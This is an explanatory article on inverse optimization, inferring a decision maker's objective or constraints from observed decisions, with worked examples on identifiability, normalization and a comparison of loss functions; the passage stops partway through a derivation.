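# Inverse optimization: inferring a decision maker's objective from observed decisions, in batch and online

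## The forward problem, the inverse problem and the data

Inverse optimization is a set of methods for inferring what a decision maker wants, or what limits them, from the decisions they make. Ordinary optimization starts from an objective (such as cost, travel time or satisfaction) and constraints, and finds the best decision. Inverse optimization starts from decisions and finds an objective or constraints under which those decisions are the best available, or close to it. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, survey uses in transport, health care and power systems, where researchers estimate drivers' route preferences from the routes they take, or clinicians' aims from the treatments they give. Asking people directly is often no substitute because, as Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd (2011) point out in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function*, consumers themselves cannot write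 down their utility functions.

### A shopper with changing prices

A shopper visits the same store every week. Prices change while her tastes and budget stay the same, and she always buys the basket she likes best among those she can afford. Economists describe her tastes by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to baskets she prefers. An observer, whom this literature calls the learner, sees the prices and the basket she buys each week and tries to infer her utility function. *Generalized Inverse Optimization through Online Learning* (Dong, Chen and Zeng, 2018) simulates this shopper with ten products, a budget of 40, and prices drawn at random between 5 and 25.

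The general version of her weekly problem is the forward problem:

minimize f(x, u, θ) over x, subject to g(x, u, θ) ≤ 0.

Here x is the decision (the basket), u is the signal (the prices) and θ is the hidden parameter (the numbers in her utility function). The function f is the objective, and g collects the constraints, such as the budget. Maximizing utility is the same as minimizing its negative, so we can always write the problem as a minimization. The solution set S(u, θ) contains every decision that is optimal for u and θ, and there may be one or many.

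In the shopper's problem, u and θ are both numbers, but the learner knows u, which varies across observations, and does not know θ, which stays fixed. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2015) gives the example of a homeowner who sets an air conditioner. The signal is the outside temperature and the decision is the thermostat setting. The hidden parameter has one component for how the homeowner trades comfort against energy use and another for the temperature they prefer.

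The learner records an observed decision y, which is not always x. Aswani and colleagues give three reasons why y may not be optimal: the measurement is off, the person chose imperfectly, or the assumed form of the forward problem is wrong. Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, model the noise in two ways. It can enter after the choice, as when a meter misreads a thermostat, and then y may violate the constraints. It can also enter before the choice, because the person acts on a slightly wrong version of their own objective, in which case y is optimal for a slightly different problem and always feasible. They also note that existing methods generally return a single best estimate of θ with no measure of its uncertainty.

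With N pairs of signals and decisions in hand, the inverse problem in its strict form is to find a θ, within some set Θ of candidates, such that

yᵢ ∈ S(uᵢ, θ) for every i = 1, …, N.

In their survey, Chan and colleagues call this the classical version. With noisy data there is often no such θ, so in what they call the data-driven version, the learner looks for the θ with the smallest total misfit, measured by one of several loss functions. Both versions contain the forward problem, since checking a candidate θ requires knowing what the shopper would have bought if θ were her true parameter. A problem with another optimization problem among its constraints is called a bilevel program, and much of the work in this field goes into removing the inner level.

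### Convexity, optimality conditions and duality

Nearly all of the methods rely on the forward problem being convex. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph:

f(αx + (1 − α)z) ≤ αf(x) + (1 − α)f(z) for all α between 0 and 1.

If the feasible set is convex too, meaning that it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, then a decision that is at least as good as all nearby feasible decisions is at least as good as every feasible decision. There may be more than one optimal decision. Dong and colleagues give the example of minimizing x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, where every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 is optimal. A learner can therefore have the right objective and still predict a different point on that line from the one observed.

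Strong convexity rules this out. A differentiable function f is λ-strongly convex, for some λ > 0, if

(∇f(z) − ∇f(x))ᵀ(z − x) ≥ λ‖z − x‖² for all x and z,

where ∇f is the gradient, the vector of slopes. Roughly, the function curves upward at least as fast as a parabola. Suppose that x and z were both optimal. Moving from either one towards the other could not lower f, so ∇f(x)ᵀ(z − x) ≥ 0 and ∇f(z)ᵀ(x − z) ≥ 0. Adding the two shows that the left side above is at most zero, which forces x = z. So S(u, θ) contains a single decision, and "the predicted decision" has a definite meaning.

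How does one check that a decision is optimal without comparing it with every alternative? The standard tool is the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Each constraint gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 gets a number μᵢ ≥ 0, its multiplier, and x is optimal if it is feasible and

∇f(x) + Σᵢ μᵢ∇gᵢ(x) = 0, with μᵢgᵢ(x) = 0 for every i.

The equation on the left is stationarity, which means that at the optimum, the constraints block any direction in which the objective would still improve. The equation on the right is complementary slackness, which means that any constraint that does not hold with equality has multiplier zero. For convex problems that satisfy a mild regularity condition, a point is optimal if and only if it satisfies the KKT conditions.

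Multipliers also act as prices, and this is where duality comes in. The Lagrangian, which Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Duality*, describe as a weighted sum of the objective and constraint functions, replaces each hard constraint by a charge of μᵢ per unit of violation (and a credit per unit of slack). Minimizing it over x, with the constraints dropped, can only give a value at or below the true optimum. The dual problem is to choose the prices that make this lower bound as high as possible, and for the same well-behaved convex problems the two values meet:

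max over μ ≥ 0 of [ min over x of f(x) + Σᵢ μᵢgᵢ(x) ] = min of f(x) over feasible x.

That equality is strong duality. Inverse optimization can use either strong duality or the KKT conditions to rewrite the statement "y is optimal for θ" as equations and inequalities in which θ appears explicitly, which removes the inner optimization problem.

### An example small enough to solve by hand

Suppose a person chooses an amount x of some good, with at most u available. The first sliver is worth θ per unit to them, and the worth of a further unit falls by one for each unit they already have. Their total benefit is θx − ½x², so the forward problem is

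minimize ½x² − θx subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ u.

The signal is the positive cap u, which changes from one occasion to the next. The hidden parameter θ has the true value θ_true = 2. The slope of the objective is x − θ, so the strong convexity inequality holds with λ = 1 and there is always exactly one best amount.

To find it, write μ₁ for the multiplier on x ≥ 0 and μ₂ for the multiplier on x ≤ u. The KKT conditions are

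x − θ − μ₁ + μ₂ = 0, μ₁x = 0, μ₂(x − u) = 0, μ₁ ≥ 0, μ₂ ≥ 0.

If x lies strictly between 0 and u, both multipliers are zero and x = θ. If x = 0, then μ₂ = 0 and μ₁ = −θ, which is allowed only when θ ≤ 0. And if x = u, then μ₁ = 0 and μ₂ = θ − u, which is allowed only when θ ≥ u. Together these give

x = min{max{θ, 0}, u},

that is, θ cut off at 0 and at u. With θ_true = 2 the person takes 2 whenever the cap is 2 or more, and takes everything available when it is less: a cap of 5 gives 2, a cap of 1 gives 1.

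We can also use the cap of 1 to check duality. The person's objective value at the cap is ½ − 2 = −1.5. If a penalty of μ for each unit above the cap replaced the cap itself (with μ between 0 and 2), the person would choose 2 − μ, which gives a lower bound of −½(2 − μ)² − μ. This bound is highest at μ = 1, where it also equals −1.5. This value of μ is the multiplier μ₂ = θ − u = 1 from the KKT conditions, and it is the rate at which the person's objective would improve if the cap rose slightly.

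*Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* (Chen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2021) discusses forward problems with the objective ½xᵀPx − θᵀx over a region that depends on u, where P is a matrix that makes the objective strongly convex. Setting P = 1 and taking the region to be the interval from 0 to u gives the example above.

### From shortest paths to noisy decisions

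Geophysicists were the first to study inverse problems, according to Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, who trace the interest among optimization researchers to work on shortest paths. In that work, Burton and Toint (1992), in *On an instance of the inverse shortest paths problem*, start from road planners who have an estimate c̄ of the cost of each road segment. Drivers weigh time, distance and money in their own way, so the routes they take may not be the cheapest under c̄. The inverse problem is to change the estimates as little as possible so that the observed routes become cheapest:

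minimize ½ Σᵢ (cᵢ − c̄ᵢ)² subject to c ≥ 0 and to no alternative costing less than an observed route.

In one of Burton and Toint's small networks, an observed route costs 31 under the initial estimates while the cheapest route between the same two points costs 13, so the estimates must change until no route is cheaper than the observed one. Each comparison between two routes is a linear inequality in the costs c. Their number can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the algorithm adds violated comparisons one at a time. The same method applies to earthquakes, where the route is the path of a seismic wave and the unknown costs are travel times through cells of rock. There is no decision maker in this case, but the method needs only that waves arrive by the fastest path. Burton and Toint knew of no earlier method designed for the problem.

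Ahuja and Orlin extended the idea from paths to linear programs, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Given a cost vector c and a feasible decision x₀, they look for the cost vector d closest to c that makes x₀ optimal. They proved that this inverse problem is itself a linear program if closeness means the sum of the absolute changes, or the largest single change. The KKT conditions show why. For the constraints Ax ≥ b, the decision x₀ is optimal under d exactly when

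Aᵀμ = d for some μ ≥ 0, with μᵢ = 0 wherever x₀ leaves slack.

Since x₀ is data, the learner knows in advance which constraints have slack, so the remaining conditions are linear in the unknowns d and μ. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) notes that the cost vectors that pass the test form a cone. The result has uses beyond inferring preferences. Ahuja and Orlin also describe a planner who knows which traffic flow would be best for everyone and looks for the smallest tolls that would lead drivers to choose it.

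Economists had been working on a close relative of the problem since 1938, when Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first; if she is consistent, she will not reveal the opposite on another day. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, recount how Sydney Afriat in 1967 turned this into a test on a finite list of prices p_t and purchases x_t. Some utility function explains all the purchases if and only if there are numbers U_t and μ_t > 0 such that

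U_s − U_t ≤ μ_t p_tᵀ(x_s − x_t) for all pairs of observations s and t.

U_t is the utility of the basket at observation t, and μ_t is the KKT multiplier on the shopper's budget. Afriat's test therefore amounts to a classical inverse problem with almost no assumption about the shape of the utility function. The drawback is that a utility function that explains past purchases need not predict future ones, as Chen and Kılınç-Karzan observe. They credit Beigman and Vohra (2006) with starting the line of work on prediction with statistical guarantees.

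By 2011, research on inverse optimization had shifted its emphasis to problems with many observations, any of which might be inexact. Keshavarz and colleagues assume that the objective is a weighted sum of functions fixed in advance, and look for the weights that bring the KKT conditions closest to holding across all N observations. This is a convex problem, so a computer can solve it efficiently. In their test, a simulated shopper buys five products at 200 different price settings, maximizing utility minus the amount she pays. Her true utility is a sum of square roots and the fitted one is quadratic, so the model is wrong by construction, yet the relative error was 5.4% on the data used for fitting and 6% on fresh data. The simulated purchases were exactly optimal, so the test provides evidence about fitting a wrong model but little about handling noisy data. They also fitted a simple controller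 to 100 steps of a more sophisticated automatic controller's behaviour. The simple controller's average cost was 173.4, against 173.0 for the original.

### Hidden objectives and hidden constraints

θ can appear in the constraints as well as the objective. For example, the learner may know the shopper's utility and want to infer her budget. Dong and colleagues treat both tasks for the same simulated shopper, learning ten unknown numbers for her utility and one for her budget. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh (2020) infer the constraints of a linear program from a known cost vector and a set of observed decisions, which they describe as the opposite of the usual practice.

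When only the objective is unknown, the set of available options is the same for every candidate θ, but when the constraints are unknown, the set changes with θ, so a decision that is feasible under one candidate may be impossible under another. In the one-variable example, suppose the learner knows that θ = 2 but cannot see the cap. A person who takes 1 must have had a cap of exactly 1, while a person who takes 2 could have had any cap of 2 or more. Most of the theory for online methods concerns hidden objectives. Dong and colleagues state their algorithm for both cases but, for convenience, assume known constraints in their main analysis.

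### Data in a batch and data in a stream

A batch learner has all N pairs at the start and fits one θ to them. An online learner receives the pairs one at a time. At round t it has an estimate θ_t based only on the earlier rounds. It then receives the new signal and decision, compares its prediction with what the person did, and revises the estimate to θ_{t+1}. It need not store the earlier pairs. Dong and colleagues have in mind online retailers that want to update their model of a customer after each purchase without refitting the whole history, and Chen and Kılınç-Karzan give the example of a streaming service that watches what a user clicks on. In their setting the learner does not choose the signals, so it cannot avoid a run of uninformative ones. Online learners are usually judged by regret, which compares the learner's total loss over all rounds with that of the best single θ chosen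 using all the data.

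## What observed decisions can and cannot determine

Even perfect data can leave θ undetermined. In the one-variable example, the person takes θ units or the cap u, whichever is less. If the learner sees them take 1 when the cap is 1, every θ of 1 or more fits, and more days with the same cap would not narrow it down. If they take 2 when the cap is 3, only θ = 2 fits, because they took less than the cap allowed.

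A parameter is identifiable if no other candidate value leads to the same decisions for every signal that can occur. Identifiability therefore depends on both the signals and the forward problem. Chan and colleagues use the term inverse-feasible set for all values of θ that make an observed decision exactly optimal. With the cap of 1, this set contains every value from 1 upwards, and with the cap of 3 it contains only the number 2.

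### Three aims

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the learner wants θ for. An economist who wants to know how much homeowners value comfort needs θ_true itself. A retailer who forecasts purchases can use any θ that predicts them correctly. A company that wants software to take over from an experienced planner needs decisions as good as the planner's, even if they are different.

Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, give a separate error measure for each aim. Write x(u, θ) for the predicted decision and E for the average over signals. Then the three measures are

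- parameter error: ‖θ − θ_true‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences;
- decision error: E‖x(u, θ) − x(u, θ_true)‖²;
- decision regret: E[f(x(u, θ), u, θ_true) − f(x(u, θ_true), u, θ_true)].

Decision regret is the average loss from acting on θ, judged by the true objective. For the linear objectives that Li and colleagues study, a small decision error guarantees a small decision regret, because nearly identical baskets have nearly identical costs. A small decision regret does not guarantee a small decision error, because two very different baskets can cost nearly the same. A small decision error limits the parameter error only under an extra condition that prevents different parameters from producing the same decisions.

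Suppose θ_true = 2, but a learner that has seen only caps of 1 or less estimates θ = 5. The parameter error is 3, yet every prediction is correct while the caps stay at 1 or below. If the cap then rises to 3, the learner recommends 3, whereas the person would choose 2. The recommendation has a true objective value of −1.5 instead of −2. An estimate that predicts well enough under one range of signals may therefore be useless under another.

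### All the costs that explain a purchase

Ahuja and Orlin's inverse linear program shows what a single decision determines when the objective is linear. Suppose a cook buys x₁ kilograms of one food and x₂ of another, and needs enough of two nutrients:

x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4, 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 6, x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The cook minimizes c₁x₁ + c₂x₂, where each coefficient reflects both the food's price and the effort of preparing it, so the learner cannot determine it from a price label. The cook buys (1.6, 1.2), which meets both nutrient requirements exactly.

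By the KKT conditions, this purchase is optimal exactly when

c = μ₁(1, 2) + μ₂(3, 1) for some μ₁, μ₂ ≥ 0.

The constraints x₁, x₂ ≥ 0 have slack, so their multipliers are zero and they drop out. The remaining costs form the cone between the directions (1, 2) and (3, 1), in which the ratio c₂/c₁ runs from 1/3 to 2. The ratio cannot be higher because if the second food cost more than twice as much as the first, the cook could save money by replacing a little of it with twice as much of the first. This swap would keep the first nutrient at 4 and increase the second.

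If the prior guess is (1, 3), the nearest cost vector in the cone is the solution of

minimize |c₁ − 1| + |c₂ − 3| subject to c₁ = μ₁ + 3μ₂, c₂ = 2μ₁ + μ₂, μ₁, μ₂ ≥ 0.

This becomes a linear program once we write each absolute value as an amount above the guess plus an amount below it. The guessed ratio of 3 is too high. Lowering c₂ to 2 would correct it with a distance of 1, but raising c₁ to 1.5 corrects it with a distance of only 0.5, so the solution is (1.5, 3). If we instead measure distance by the largest single change, the solution is (4/3, 8/3), which also has a ratio of 2.

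The estimate (1.5, 3) explains the purchase perfectly, but using it to choose a basket can lead to a bad choice. Under these costs, the cook's basket and a basket with 4 kilograms of the first food and none of the second both cost 6, so a solver could return either. If the true costs are (2, 1), which also lie in the cone, the cook's basket costs 4.4 and the other costs 8. Ties like this arise because the estimate is on the edge of the cone. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2024) propose using the incenter, a cost vector well inside the cone.

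More decisions can narrow the cone. Suppose the shop later stocks other varieties of the two foods, so that the constraints have rows (1, 1) and (4, 1), and the cook again buys the basket that meets both exactly. This purchase alone allows ratios from 1/4 to 1, but only ratios from 1/3 to 1 explain both purchases. If only the required amounts had changed, a second purchase that again met both exactly would have left the cone unchanged.

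When decisions must be integers, the KKT conditions no longer certify optimality. Chan and colleagues explain that the learner can instead compare the observed decision with every extreme point of the feasible region, much as Burton and Toint compare routes, but the number of comparisons can again be exponential.

### Scale and the zero objective

Multiplying both costs by ten makes every basket ten times as expensive but doesn't change how the baskets rank. So with a linear objective, observed decisions can identify at most the direction of the costs, and no amount of data can identify their scale.

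Setting both multipliers to zero gives c = (0, 0). Every basket then costs nothing, so every feasible decision is optimal. The zero vector therefore fits any data set, and methods do return it. If the prior guess in the cook's problem had been (−1, −3), the nearest cost vector in the cone would have been (0, 0). Noise can also lead to the zero vector. If someone records the purchase as (2, 2), which exceeds both requirements, no constraint binds, and zero is the only cost vector that makes the recorded purchase optimal. Li and colleagues point out the same weakness in the suboptimality loss, which measures how much worse the observed decision is than the best one under the estimated objective. That loss is zero at any θ in the candidate set that makes the objective zero.

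The standard remedy is normalization, which restricts the candidates to a set that contains only one vector for each direction and excludes zero. One algorithm in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (Bärmann, Martin and colleagues, 2018) does this by requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. In the cook's problem, the first purchase then leaves a line segment of candidates from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.33, 0.67), and the second shortens it to the segment from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.5, 0.5). Fixing the sum is harmless, but requiring non-negative weights assumes something about what the decision maker wants. Limiting only the size of the weights is not enough, because it still allows zero.

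It is also possible to fix one coefficient. Aswani and colleagues do so in their thermostat example, with the setting x and the outside temperature u in degrees Fahrenheit:

minimize θ₁(x − 76)² + (x − θ₂ − u)² subject to 70 ≤ x ≤ 76.

The first term favours a high setting, which saves energy, and the second favours a comfortable one. The comfort term has weight one, so θ₁ measures the importance of energy relative to comfort. The one-variable example also has a fixed coefficient, the ½ on x². Because of this, θ = 0 is not a trivial solution there. It describes a person who buys nothing, so a single positive purchase rules it out.

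Normalizing the weights is not enough to identify them. Kitaoka (2026), in *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs*, studies experts who maximize a weighted sum of known features. For almost every normalized weight vector, the best achievable features are unique in every observed situation. Ties are therefore rare, which helps prediction. But when the options are finite in number, the unique best features beat every alternative by some margin, so a small enough change in the weights leaves all the observed choices the same. A finite data set of this kind therefore always leaves a range of possible weights. Kitaoka guarantees that the algorithm reaches weights that explain every observation, but these need not be the true weights.

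### When only θ_true fits

Aswani and colleagues give a formal condition for identifiability with noisy data. It requires a unique θ_true in the candidate set Θ with three properties:

1. The observed decision is y = x + w, where x is in S(u, θ_true). The noise w has mean zero and finite variance, and it is independent of both u and x.
2. For every other θ in Θ, there is a set of signals with positive probability for which S(u, θ) and S(u, θ_true) are a positive distance apart.
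3. For each θ in Θ, the probability of a signal for which S(u, θ) contains more than one decision is zero.

Under the first clause, the model is right and the errors average out. A meter that always reads one degree too high would violate this clause, and the learner would attribute the extra degree to the homeowner's taste.

The second clause requires every wrong candidate to predict a different decision from the true objective on some signals that occur. In the one-variable example with θ_true = 2, this holds if caps above 2 have positive probability. If all caps are 2 or less, θ = 2 and θ = 7 always predict the same decisions. Aswani and colleagues give the example of minimizing (x − θ − u)² subject to x ≤ 1, where θ is between 0 and 2. If the signal u is always zero, a decision of 1 fits any θ from 1 to 2. If the signal is sometimes −1, the preferred point on those occasions is θ − 1,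 which never exceeds the limit, so the decision reveals θ. The signal moves the preferred point in this example and the limit in the one-variable example, but in both cases the learner needs some observations where the constraint does not bind.

The third clause is needed because a candidate with a very large solution set can fit well while predicting almost nothing, since almost any observed decision will be close to some member of the set. The extreme case is the zero cost vector, which makes every feasible decision optimal. The clause holds whenever the objective is strictly convex. It also holds for linear programs whose coefficients come from a continuous distribution, since exact ties then have probability zero. A linear objective without normalization violates the second clause, because doubling the costs gives the same solution sets, and also the third, because it allows zero costs.

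The second clause refers to the unknown θ_true, so a learner cannot check it directly, but can check whether each pair of candidates would imply different decisions for some plausible signal. Even when the condition holds, a poor fitting method can converge to the wrong value, so the estimator's consistency needs a separate proof.

Bärmann and colleagues give an example where exact recovery is impossible. An expert maximizes c_trueᵀx with c_true = (0, 1), so only the second component of a decision matters. In every round, all the available decisions have a first component of zero. A learner who guesses (1 − ε, ε), for a tiny positive ε, puts almost all the weight on the wrong component and still makes an optimal decision every time. The distance between the guess and the truth is 2(1 − ε), close to 2, which is the largest possible distance between two normalized weight vectors. The learner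 can also badly misjudge the value of a decision. If the only option is (0, 1), its true value is 1 and its estimated value is ε.

The form of the objective can also make a parameter hard to infer. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan describe a case in which one component of θ multiplies a function of the decision that is zero almost everywhere. This component hardly ever affects a choice, and they warn that any sensible method may then fail to give useful guarantees.

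Bärmann and colleagues aim for decisions as good as the expert's, and one of their experiments shows that a learner can achieve this without fully recovering the expert's utilities. A simulated customer chooses among 1,000 indivisible goods within a budget, and the learner updates its estimate of the customer's utilities over 1,000 rounds. The average error in the value of the decisions, counting both the true and the estimated utilities, fell from 0.20 after 10 rounds to less than 0.01 at the end. The distance between the estimated and true utilities levelled off at about 0.1, which means roughly 5% of the total weight was on the wrong goods. When the researchers froze the estimate after round 100, it still led to choices about as good as the customer's for the remaining 900 rounds. New prices and budgets came from the same distribution throughout, so the experiment does not test the estimate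 on prices and budgets unlike those it was learned from.

Good decisions sometimes imply correct predictions. If every wrong choice falls short of the best choice by at least a fixed amount Δ in true utility, a learner whose total shortfall is R can have made at most R/Δ wrong choices. Bärmann and colleagues use this argument to show that the share of rounds in which the learner chooses differently from the expert goes to zero. With yes-or-no decisions and a unique best choice, such a Δ exists whenever the true weights are rational numbers, but it can be so small that convergence is very slow.

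### Unknown constraints

Suppose the learner knows the objective and wants to infer the constraints. From a noise-free decision, the learner can infer that the decision was feasible and that anything strictly better was not. If the cook's costs are known to be (2, 1), the purchase of (1.6, 1.2) for 4.4 implies that every feasible basket satisfies 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 4.4. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh build their method on this implied constraint. As Chan and colleagues explain, once this constraint is in the model, the learner need only choose the other constraints so that the observed decision is feasible.

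The purchase gives little information about whether baskets that cost more than 4.4 were allowed, since the cook had no reason to buy them either way. In general, constraints that never bind don't affect the decisions, so they can't be inferred from them.

When the objective and the constraints are both unknown, each can stand in for the other. If a person takes 1 unit every day, they may want exactly 1, or they may want more and have a cap of 1. The cook's purchase is no better. The guess (1, 3) lies outside the cone, but it explains the purchase perfectly if the cook also follows an unrecorded rule that x₁ + 3x₂ must be at least 5.2, which is exactly what the basket provides. The same trick works for any other cost vector, so without some restriction on the constraints, one purchase rules out no costs at all. (A similar ambiguity arises between unusual preferences and errors of reasoning.)

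The right variation can separate the two. Suppose the person who takes 1 unit a day must now pay a price p per unit and so wants θ − p units. At a price of 0.5, someone with θ = 1 and a high cap cuts back to 0.5, while someone with θ = 2 and a cap of 1 still takes 1. At a price of 1.5, the second person takes 0.5, which reveals that θ = 2.

Chan and colleagues describe a way to estimate a linear program's costs and required amounts together when the rest of the constraints are known. The complementary slackness conditions then contain products of unknown slacks and unknown multipliers, so the problem is no longer linear. Adding a binary variable for each constraint to indicate whether it binds makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program. Solving it gives the costs and amounts that explain the observed decisions while staying closest to prior guesses for both. With little data, the estimates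 depend heavily on those guesses.

Methods for learning objectives do not readily extend to learning the required amounts in a linear program, even though those amounts become the objective of its dual. Bärmann and colleagues note that the learner would have to observe the expert's optimal multipliers, which people's purchases do not include. The guarantee would also cover only the dual problem, and the researchers suspect that it does not carry over to the original decisions in general.

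Another approach is to claim only what the data support under every plausible objective. If the learner knows only that θ is between 2 and 4, and the person takes 1, then amounts slightly above 1 would have been better for every θ in that range, so they must have been unavailable. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) uses the KKT conditions to find regions guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe, and leaves the rest undecided.

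Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer shared constraints from several demonstrators whose goals differ and are unknown, assuming that all of the demonstrated behaviour is safe. If the safe set is convex, any weighted average of safe behaviours is also safe, so the weighted averages of the demonstrations form a region that the learner can treat as safe, even if the demonstrators are far from optimal. If they are nearly optimal, their different goals lead them to different parts of the safe set's boundary, and the estimated region converges to the true safe set.

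## Ways to measure misfit between a model and observed decisions

When some θ makes every observed decision exactly optimal, the learner can use any test for optimality, such as comparing objective values, checking the KKT conditions, or solving the forward problem to see whether y is among the solutions. With noisy data, every candidate may fail the test, so the learner has to decide which failures are small. Chan and colleagues explain that different optimality conditions then lead to different loss functions, which can rank the same candidates differently.

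The learner cannot compute the most direct loss, the gap between the estimated and true objective values, because it sees only decisions, not objective values (Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, 2015, *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*). More data would not help, because any strictly increasing transformation of the objective leads to the same decisions. The learner therefore has to judge θ by the decisions it implies. The losses below are for a single pair (u, y), and a batch learner averages them over all N pairs.

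### Losses based on the predicted decision

The prediction loss is the squared distance from the observed decision to the nearest one that is optimal under θ:

ℓ_pred(θ) = min over x in S(u, θ) of ‖y − x‖².

Computing the predictability loss requires solving the forward problem under θ but does not require knowing θ_true. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues consider it best suited to a learner who wants to predict decisions.

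The suboptimality loss, which the same researchers introduced, compares values instead of decisions:

ℓ_sub(θ) = f(y, u, θ) − min over feasible x of f(x, u, θ).

It measures how much the person lost by choosing y, if θ were their true parameter. The learner can compute this too without θ_true.

The estimate loss compares the same two decisions, but judges them by the true objective. With x(u, θ) for the predicted decision, it is

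ℓ_est(θ) = f(x(u, θ), u, θ_true) − f(y, u, θ_true).

The estimate loss is what the person would lose by following the learner's recommendation. If y is optimal, the average of this loss over signals is the decision regret. Since the loss contains θ_true, researchers can compute it in simulations and bound it in proofs, but a learner with real data cannot minimize it directly. An exception is a related framework called "smart predict, then optimize", where the training data include the past objectives, as *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya, 2025) notes. The estimate loss can also be negative, which happens when the recommendation is better than what the person did. In the one-variable example with θ_true = 2, suppose a person in a hurry takes 1 when the cap is 3. A learner with the correct estimate recommends 2, and its estimate loss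 is −2 − (−1.5) = −0.5.

If y is optimal under θ_true, the suboptimality and estimate losses are the same formula with θ and θ_true swapped.

### Losses based on optimality conditions

If the forward problem is convex and f is differentiable, y is optimal exactly when no feasible move from y starts out downhill, that is, when ∇f(y, u, θ)ᵀ(z − y) ≥ 0 for every feasible z. Here ∇f is the gradient with respect to the decision. A condition of this form is called a variational inequality, and the variational-inequality loss is the largest violation of it:

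ℓ_VI(θ) = max over feasible z of ∇f(y, u, θ)ᵀ(y − z).

The first-order loss is the most the person could have gained by moving away from the observed decision y if the objective's slope had stayed the same as at y. A linear objective has a constant slope, so in that case this loss equals the suboptimality loss. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, who use the name "first-order loss", note that the approach also works for equilibrium problems, where several people's decisions depend on one another.

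The KKT-residual loss measures how far y is from satisfying the KKT conditions, with the multipliers chosen to make the violation as small as possible. Keshavarz and colleagues used this idea in their 2011 method. With squared residuals and a feasible y, it is

ℓ_KKT(θ) = min over μ ≥ 0 of ‖∇f(y, u, θ) + Σᵢ μᵢ∇gᵢ(y, u)‖² + Σᵢ (μᵢgᵢ(y, u))².

The learner can compute both of these losses without θ_true and without first predicting a decision under θ. But they are harder to interpret than a distance or a loss of value. The KKT-residual loss adds quantities in different units, since the stationarity residual is in utility per unit of the good and the complementary slackness residual is in utility. Measuring the good in grams instead of kilograms therefore changes how much weight each residual gets.

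### One decision under five losses

Take the one-variable example again, where the person minimizes ½x² − θx with x between 0 and the cap u. Suppose the cap is 3 and the person takes 2, which is optimal for θ_true = 2. Here are the losses for four candidate values of θ:

| Loss | θ = −1 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 4 | Needs θ_true? | Convex in θ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No | Not in general |
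| Suboptimality | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Estimate | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | Not in general |
| Variational-inequality | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | No | Yes |
| KKT-residual | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | No | Yes |

The "yes" entries for convexity assume that the learner knows the constraints and that the objective is linear in θ for any fixed decision.

For example, when θ = 4, the predicted decision is the cap of 3, so the prediction loss is (2 − 3)² = 1. Under θ = 4, the objective is −6 at the observed decision and −7.5 at the predicted one, so the suboptimality loss is 1.5. The true objective is −2 at the observed decision and −1.5 at the predicted one, so the estimate loss is 0.5. The slope at 2 under θ = 4 is 2 − 4 = −2, so a linear estimate of the gain from moving one unit up to the cap is 2. The actual gain is 1.5 because the slope flattens along the way.

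For the KKT-residual loss, stationarity requires a multiplier of 2 on the cap to cancel the slope of −2, but complementary slackness requires a multiplier of zero because the cap has slack of 1. A multiplier of 1 minimizes the sum of squared residuals. Each condition then has a residual of size 1, so the loss is 2.

All five losses are zero at θ = 2, but they differ at other values of θ. The prediction loss is the same for θ = 1 and θ = 4, because both predictions are off by one unit, while the suboptimality loss is three times as large for θ = 4 as for θ = 1. Every θ of 3 or more gives a prediction of 3, so the prediction loss stays at 1, but the suboptimality loss keeps growing and reaches 97.5 at θ = 100.

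The prediction loss is not convex. At θ = −2, 0 and 2 it is 4, 4 and 0, but convexity would require the value at θ = 0 to be at most 2, the average of the other two. Convexity fails because the predicted decision is to take nothing for every θ of zero or less, so the loss is flat there. A learner that starts at θ = −1 and uses the slope of the loss therefore has no indication that θ should increase. The estimate loss is half the prediction loss in this example, so it has the same problem.

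Chen and Kılınç-Karzan show that both losses can also fail to be convex when the objective is linear. In their example, a person chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimize θx, with θ_true = 1. The optimal x jumps from 1 to −1 as θ rises past zero. The estimate loss is 2 at θ = −1, 2 at θ = −½ and 0 at θ = 1, but a convex loss with the same values at θ = −1 and θ = 1 would be at most 1.5 at θ = −½. The result is the same if x can only be −1 or 1. Dong and colleagues add an assumption that makes the prediction loss convex.

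### Why the suboptimality loss is convex

Chen and Kılınç-Karzan consider objectives of the form

f(x, u, θ) = f₁(x, u) + f₂(θ, u) + θᵀc(x),

where c turns a decision into a list of features, one for each component of θ. In the one-variable example, f₁ is ½x², f₂ is zero and c(x) is −x. The form also covers several standard utility functions from economics, sometimes after a transformation. Cobb–Douglas utility, for example, is a product of powers of the quantities, and its logarithm is linear in the exponents.

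Subtracting the smallest value of f is the same as taking the largest difference, so

ℓ_sub(θ) = max over feasible x of [ f₁(y, u) − f₁(x, u) + θᵀ(c(y) − c(x)) ].

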